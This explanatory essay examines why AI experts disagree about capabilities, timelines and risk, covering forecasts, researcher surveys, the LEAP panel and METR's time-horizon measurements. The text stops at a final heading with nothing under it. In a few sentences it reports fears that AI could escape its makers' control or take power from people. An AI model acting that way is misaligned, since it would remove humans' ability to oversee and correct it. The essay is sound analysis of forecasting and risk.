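# Why AI experts disagree about capabilities and risk, and how a non-specialist should set priorities

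## The experts and the three questions that divide them

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and the economists and forecasters who follow their work disagree about what AI systems can do, how quickly they will improve and how dangerous they are. Some expect machines to outperform every human expert within two or three years, and part of that group fears that such machines could take control away from people or kill them. Others expect a change on the scale of electricity or the internet, spread over decades. Both camps include people with long publication records and senior posts, so credentials alone do not show which is right.

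In a conversation on 27 November 2026 for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI that does AI research makes AI progress much faster. Patel's version of the question also required the loop to produce systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project and was lead author of its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at 10–20%. They differ mainly over whether better software can keep the loop going on a fixed stock of chips. They also agreed on a good deal. Neither saw a huge gap between their estimates, and both thought that even the lower one called for a serious plan.

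### Three separate questions

Disputes like this one mix three questions: what AI systems can do now, how they will develop, and whether action today can change the outcome. Answering one does not settle the others.

Experts disagree even about what current AI systems can do, although anyone can test the public ones. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. They concluded in a November 2026 report that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI itself was helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) compares that result with figures from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, which show only a small increase on a similar measure. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies differ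 or only their measurements do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that records of everyday work inside OpenAI and Google show far less ability than the well-known charts suggest, because those charts rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

People who agree about the present may still disagree about the future. In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the rival essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published a list of shared views in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might still botch a flight booking in 2029. Some of them had attended a workshop that summer to look for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none, though they disagreed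 "wildly" about the long run. One of their shared expectations, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks dated. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof, made with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The two groups expected very different futures but agreed on much of what to do. Both wanted independent audits of AI developers, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and a ban on autonomous AI control of critical systems. Both also regarded alignment, the problem of training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations, as unsolved.

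Fazl Barez, a safety researcher at Oxford, combines the positions differently. In The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* (2026), he rejects the *AI 2027* timetable but says no expert really disputes that AI could be humanity's last technology if alignment stays unsolved. He probably overstates the agreement. The claim is conditional, and he leaves open how likely the bad outcome is, so people who put the danger at 1% and at 50% could both accept it.

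People who share a fear of AI disaster still disagree about what would help. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or topples the government. Christiano wants a pause, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), and has kept the board seat. Yoshua Bengio's open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) urges employees with the same worry to leave. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR and examine such companies from outside, as Benton explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). These choices suggest quite different judgements about where one person can have influence. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially,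 while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

### What the numbers mean

Erdil's 20% is a degree of belief, meaning how confident Erdil is that an intelligence explosion will happen, on a scale from 0 (certain it will not) to 100 (certain it will). It is not based on a record of past intelligence explosions. In betting terms, Erdil should regard 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event occurs, and Kokotajlo should be willing to pay more than 50 cents for the same ticket.

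One outcome will be only modest evidence of which of them judged better. If the explosion comes before 2029, Kokotajlo will have given it more than 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did (more than 50% against 20%). If it doesn't, Erdil will have given that result more than 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did (80% against less than 50%). With a long record of forecasts, we could check whether the events a person rates at 20% happen about a fifth of the time, but nobody has such a record for events of this kind.

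A timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date when AI will reach a stated level. Forecasters most often name artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work. *My AI Opinions* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a commentator rather than a researcher, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

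The median of that forecast is 2034, the date with half the probability on either side. The middle half of the probability runs from 2027 to 2045, and the last quarter falls after 2045, with no end date. A median alone doesn't show this spread. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, yet he also allows up to a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. The two events are not identical, but the two figures show how much probability a forecast with a late median can still place on the next few years.

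The most likely single year tends to fall before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The title of *AI 2027* can mislead on this point. When it was published, three of its authors had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AGI in a strong sense. They thought arrival in 2027 was plausible but earlier than their central estimates.

A few extreme answers can pull the mean, or average, far from the median. Suppose nine experts put the chance of some disaster at 1% and a tenth puts it at 50%. The median is 1%, which describes the typical respondent. The mean is 5.9%, nearly all of it from one person. Means also work badly for dates, because anybody who thinks AGI may never arrive has no finite number to average. How much experts disagree with one another is also different from how unsure each expert is. Ten people could all name 2035 as their median while each thought 2028 and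 2060 quite possible.

### Verbal and real disagreement

Definitions of AGI differ so much that a system could meet one years before another, so the choice of definition can move a forecast by years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list many definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". A definition common in surveys requires machines that do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and a stricter one requires systems that match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" is defined by a change in society as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, with no test of ability.

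A disagreement is verbal if it disappears once both people say what they mean. Sarma and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be right, since the researcher is forecasting when a capability will first exist and the economist is forecasting its effect on the economy. One person can hold both views. Astral Codex Ten gives even odds that, once AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will take over half of them in practice in less than ten years. Adding ten years to a median of 2034 for that capability gives roughly 2044, though medians do not strictly add.

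Kokotajlo and Erdil have a real disagreement. They answered the same question, with the same deadline, and their probabilities still differ by a factor of at least two and a half. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. To test whether a disagreement is real, a reader can ask whether both parties could accept the same written terms for a bet and would still take opposite sides. If so, better definitions will not reconcile them.

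Warnings of disaster also need to be specific, because an estimate of the probability of one event can't be used for another. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but many warnings use looser words. When Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote in November 2026 of a fear that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3–12 months, readers asked what that meant. An OpenAI employee known as roon complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for total extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. Mowshowitz distinguishes three dates: when AI takes over AI research, when humanity passes the point of no return and its decisions no longer matter in practice, and when everyone is dead.

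### Who counts as an expert

Machine learning researchers design and train the systems, so they know how training works and where it fails. Those at the leading companies also know things that equally skilled academics do not, because the companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the recent acceleration is clear only when one counts those internal models. Yet people who know how to build AI still disagree about where it leads. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) names Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun as the three informal "godfathers" of the field. Bengio now calls for a slowdown and regrets not having seen the most serious risks earlier. LeCun has argued that today's type of language model cannot reach human-level intelligence,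 because it lacks a model of the world and cannot plan.

AI safety researchers study how systems come to act against their developers' intentions, and how to detect or prevent it. They have usually thought longer than other specialists about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Their community is small. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Mother Jones notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, a prominent METR researcher. When safety researchers agree, they may therefore not have reached their views independently.

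Economists know how earlier technologies spread. In American manufacturing, for instance, productivity gains trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. An economist may have no special insight into next year's models, but a machine learning researcher may have just as little into how a hospital or a bank reorganises itself. Who counts as an expert therefore depends on the question, not the job title. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote by the computer scientist Narayanan, draws on economic history to argue that although capabilities are advancing very rapidly, organisations will still need decades to adapt, much as factory owners took 40 years to rebuild their plants around electric power. History is a weaker guide if AI can do much of the reorganising itself, because economists have no past case of that to study.

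Superforecasters are generalists with a documented record of accurate short-range predictions. They estimate probabilities by looking for comparable past cases, revise their estimates as news arrives, and have their forecasts scored. Many have no technical background in AI. Success on questions that resolve within months does not guarantee that they can accurately predict an unprecedented event.

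### Why the choice cannot wait

A non-specialist must decide what to support or work on while these experts still disagree, and cannot judge the technical arguments unaided. Narayanan told an audience of machine learning researchers that someone who expects AI to replace nearly all human work within a few years might sensibly try to build wealth at once, while someone who expects it to amplify human work should spend those years building skills. Wrongly choosing the first plan would mean missing perhaps the best time in history to build skills. Donors face a similar choice, since funding research that needs ten years to produce results is partly a bet that the results won't come too late.

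Governments are used to acting without agreed probabilities. Defence planners, as Sarma and colleagues note, prepare for a war while still arguing about how likely it is. In AI policy, agreement may take a long time. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time, and finds no established process for reaching it on AI policy. The United Nations has since formed a scientific panel on AI, though Bommasani considered its exact function unclear. Bommasani's model for building consensus is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has produced six assessment reports in 37 years. At that pace, a body that started on AI today would deliver its first report around 2032, well after the period Kokotajlo and Erdil were arguing about.

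## What surveys of researchers measure

No body can yet report a consensus on AI, so the nearest substitute is to ask many researchers the same questions and count the answers. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe that poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report their own from 2012 and 2013. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

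The results of Müller and Bostrom's poll also depended heavily on whom they asked. Two of the four groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, and another consisted of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average, compared with 8% for the most-cited authors. Only 29 of those authors replied, against 72 of the 111 conference-goers, so the overall average of 18% gives more weight to people who had chosen to attend.

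### Who answers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers by inviting everyone who has published in certain leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the round it ran in October 2023. The group collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. It offered each person $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025. By then the answers were two years old, and respondents had given them less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

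Because 85% of the invited researchers did not reply, the results would be misleading if worried people had replied much more often than the rest. To guard against this, Grace and colleagues mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation, so few people could have known that the survey would ask about extinction. Of those who started answering, 95% finished. The team also looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who had not, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Neither imbalance seems to matter much for the risk questions, because industry researchers and academics gave the same median answer and highly cited researchers answered much like everyone else.

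The most persuasive check is in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where the survey's leader, Katja Grace, replies to critics. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction or a similar disaster a median probability of 5%, the same as the whole sample, so people with a strong prior interest in the danger cannot have produced that figure. The paper is less clear about respondents who had thought a lot about the subject. One table puts 71% of them above a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but another gives what appears to be the same group a median of 5%, and the two figures cannot both be right.

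Checking non-respondents cannot correct for a survey's choice of venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers there study the harms of existing systems and might well have answered differently.

### How the wording moves the date

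Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the paper calls high-level machine intelligence. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it calls full automation of labor. Both questions were about when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

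Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. That year was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every job. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. The team assigned the questions at random, so differences between the people who answered them can't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after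 a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may make it harder for respondents to imagine machines doing all of them.

The label "high-level machine intelligence" causes further confusion because Müller and Bostrom also used it, but with a much lower bar. They meant machines that can do most professions about as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues attach that easier definition to the 2023 results in their review. A reader who relied on the review would think the 2047 forecast was for something far more modest than what researchers were asked about.

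A second experiment changed only the form of the question. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated the probability of reaching it within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. For machines that beat people at every task, the first form gave a 50% chance within 17 years (by 2040) and the second within 34 years (by 2057). The published date of 2047 combines the two. However, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports no significant difference between the two forms in a survey that asked AI researchers and the public when AI will have experiences of its own.

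Someone who knows a date will give the same answer however the question is worded. These researchers seem mostly to have worked out an answer on the spot, and only 7.6% said they had previously given a great deal of thought to when such machines might arrive. The 2023 results suggest that AI researchers thought machines might well surpass people within a few decades but had no settled view about which decade.

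Comparisons between survey years are more reliable than any single forecast date, as long as the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for every task moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Even with the version of the question that produced later dates, the 2023 forecast for every task was 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. A general change in mood after ChatGPT may explain part of this, because forecasts for 32 specific tasks, most of them expected much sooner, moved by an average of only one year.

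AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The response rate fell to 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. In the table below, the first two rows come from Grace and colleagues and the third from Portfolio.

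| Survey round | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both forecasts have moved earlier in every round, and the gap between them has narrowed. The newest answers are two years old. They also probably under-represent staff at the leading AI companies, who have seen the unreleased models but publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

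In October 2026 the news site Cybernews ran a much smaller poll, of 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. With so few respondents, either figure could be off by about eight percentage points by chance alone. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is easier to meet than AI Impacts' definition. The answers are therefore compatible with the date of 2042 for machines that outperform everyone at every task, including physical work.

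### Extremely bad outcomes

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked every respondent to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist one day, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Their example of an extremely bad outcome was human extinction. The median answer for that category was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents put it at 10% or higher. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

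Respondents also answered one of three direct questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The most widely used version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. This mean was higher than for the first question, even though respondents were not told to assume that human-level machines would be built, an assumption that might be expected to raise estimates. The increase may come partly from the mention of disempowerment, which covers more than extinction, and partly from the format. In the first question, respondents had to divide 100% among extinction and four other outcomes, while the second asked for a single probability.

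Another version of the question was about the same disaster resulting from a human inability to control advanced AI. That is only one way AI advances could cause it, so the probability should be no higher than for the general question. Yet 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more, compared with 47% for the general question. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but naming a specific cause did not lower the answers.

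Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once just over half of them choose 10% or above. That share was 47% in 2023 and, across all three versions, 51% in the newer round. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents in that round answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more.

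Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Tim van Erven, who studies machine learning at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. Van Erven told Scientific American that the survey invites baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. In van Erven's view, such vague notions hide more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

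The median researcher among the thousands surveyed put the chance of extinction at 5%, which disproves the earlier claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it. The figure is much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is. One respondent who writes 5% may be thinking of a terrorist with an engineered virus, and another of a machine that escapes its makers' control, but their answers look the same. In an FAQ, Grace advises treating the numbers as rough estimates.

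Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He objected, among other things, that some of them tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. The question with five outcomes does, but this doesn't explain the high answers, because the direct question doesn't make that assumption and produced a higher mean. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and the effects of wording support that doubt.

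Questions that mention extinction are also a poor measure of how much it concerns researchers. Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when an open question asked for their main worry. Even among Grace and colleagues' respondents, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, far more than said so of any scenario in which AI has the wrong goals. A researcher can, without contradiction, give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about something nearly certain to happen.

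A median estimate leaves out respondents who think no number is justified. In a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050 at 60–80%. Some respondents called the risk low, and another group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

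### A panel that forecasts repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people every month, mostly about events whose outcomes will eventually show who was right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts whom the organisers selected because policymakers would be likely to consult them. They include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote down their reasons.

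LEAP's experts think for longer than AI Impacts' respondents, and their answers are easier to check, but they were chosen to fit the organisers' idea of an expert and do not represent a whole field. Both projects have received money from Open Philanthropy, which critics of the AI Impacts survey associate with fears about AI. LEAP shows little sign that the funder's views shaped its answers. Murphy and colleagues found that its median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

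The panel disagreed a good deal, for example about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the famous Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, so the main disagreements were within professions.

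Murphy and colleagues also compared the disagreement between experts with each expert's own stated uncertainty. On many questions, experts gave a range as well as a central estimate. Suppose two experts forecast the share of American working hours in which people will use AI in 2030. One gives a central estimate of 10% and the other 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The central estimates each lie 10 points from their average, so the variance between the experts is also 100. Each source therefore contributes half of the total variance of 200.

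LEAP's results are close to this example. Averaged over the questions that allowed a range, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. So even a non-specialist who knew which expert to believe would remove only about half the variance. In the example, the standard deviation would fall from about 14 points to 10, leaving the range of outcomes roughly 70% as wide. A plan that works only if one expert's central estimate is correct ignores that expert's own uncertainty.

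### A forecast about the panel itself

The first version of LEAP's report misstated what experts had predicted, and the error is easy to repeat. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario. The experts had actually predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

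The share of votes an expert predicts for a scenario can differ from the probability the expert gives it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 95% of the panel would recognise it if it happened and 5% would choose it mistakenly if it did not. That expert should predict a share of 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5%, which is 23%. A second expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could also predict 23%, if they expect the panel to disagree and that share of members to call it rapid. Readers noticed the problem within days of the report's release in November 2025, and the institute corrected the text to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

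LEAP gathered its forecasts for AGI in April and May 2026. They also depend on a future verdict of the panel, but this time the experts did give a probability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year, assuming that happens.

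The median expert gave an 80% chance. The median year was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median of 2047.

These dates apply only if the panel agrees before 2100. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, several years after the headline figure.

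That is later than AI Impacts' date of 2042, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person. Several differences could explain the gap. LEAP requires a product on sale, while AI Impacts asks only what is feasible. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045. LEAP's definition also refers to every occupation, and respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave much later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Because the two projects' dates mean different things, they don't show that LEAP's experts are more cautious.

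LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so unlike AI Impacts, which draws a new sample each time, it can track whether individuals change their minds. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that places credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one point. Later rounds have covered other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers benefits.

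Even a monthly panel can fall behind AI progress. In the spring 2026 round, experts predicted the length of the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

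## What it means for an AI system to be capable of a task

METR's figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview is the length of software tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The model also finished some tasks that would take a skilled person about 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. But Naam calculates that on real research work inside OpenAI, AI agents (systems that use software tools to work through a task in many steps) reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. All three figures can be accurate because they measure different things, but experts who disagree about what AI can do now often treat such figures as if they measured the same thing.

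### Four claims behind one word

"AI can fix software bugs" might mean that a system once fixed a difficult bug, or that it fixes most bugs of a stated kind. It might also mean that AI helps experienced programmers get more done, which researchers call uplift, or that software firms across the economy now produce more for each hour worked.

Different claims about what an AI system can do need different evidence. A single verified example shows that a system succeeded once, and that is sometimes enough. A theorem needs only one proof, and an attacker may need to break into a network only once. To show that a system is reliable, testers have to run it repeatedly on a defined set of tasks. To show that it helps people work better, often called uplift, they have to compare similar work done with and without AI, counting the time people spend writing instructions and checking results. An economic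 effect would appear in the output of whole industries, whatever happened at any one firm.

A fairly reliable AI system may still not save its user any time. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes, and an AI system does it correctly 80% of the time at no cost. If the programmer needs 15 minutes to check each result and redoes the failures by hand, the average task takes 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 62 minutes, which is longer than working without AI. But a simple tool that completes lines of code can save time even though it cannot finish any task alone.

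### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of reliable success. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the idea, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

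METR starts with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

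An AI agent then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and METR records every attempt as a success or a failure. It fits a curve to the results, which gives the probability p that the model will complete a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log₂ t)))

The number a reflects the model's overall ability, and the slope b reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the task's length subtracts b from the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), whether the task grows from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

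Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours, and the natural logarithm of its odds of success on a task lasting t hours is a − 0.7 log₂ t. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so a = 0.7 × log₂ 8 = 2.1. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Solving 2.1 − 0.7 log₂ t = 1.39 gives log₂ t ≈ 1, so t is about 2 hours. Two people could therefore truthfully call the same model an eight-hour model or a two-hour model, depending on which success rate they use.

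The slope of 0.7 is an illustration, because METR estimates a separate slope for each model. With a slope of 0.4, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of about 43 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a slope closer to 0.4. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR (2026) put the model's 50% horizon at 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

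### How precise the measurements are

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours six months later. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. The last model on the original chart is Mythos Preview. When METR added it in May 2026, it warned that the tasks used for testing could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

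METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, which requires enough tasks that the model fails, and METR was running out of them. When it released its current task set in January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them. A few tasks can therefore change a result substantially. In March, METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR attributes the drop mainly to a few research tasks that suited the model unusually well.

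The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the estimate. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although that would be a strictly better performance, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

Analysts disagree even more about the 80% horizons. METR's March analysis found that fitting other reasonable curves as much as doubles them for recent models. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures are about ten times too high, because they describe tasks of typical difficulty for their length and ignore how much harder some are. A non-specialist should treat any 80% horizon as a rough guide to scale.

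The growth rate of the time horizon is much more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

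### What a time horizon leaves out

METR has tried to correct several misreadings of its time horizons. A horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so a horizon of 8 hours does not mean that an agent can work unattended for 8 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of roughly the length of GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks fall into which group can get more from the model than the average suggests.

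The result also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Some jobs are worth handing over only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, but METR would need far more tasks to measure horizons at a 99% success rate, about 300 very different ones in each range of lengths. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that AI can take over, because a more capable system may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

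In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR tests contrived tasks against a small and biased sample of people, and so provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. METR's own results give some support to the objection about the tasks, since its agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks whether it passes. The objection about the sample matters less for the trend. If METR's professionals were all twice as slow as they should be, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. A bias that affected only long tasks would be more serious, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out without more data from METR.

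### Success on real work inside AI companies

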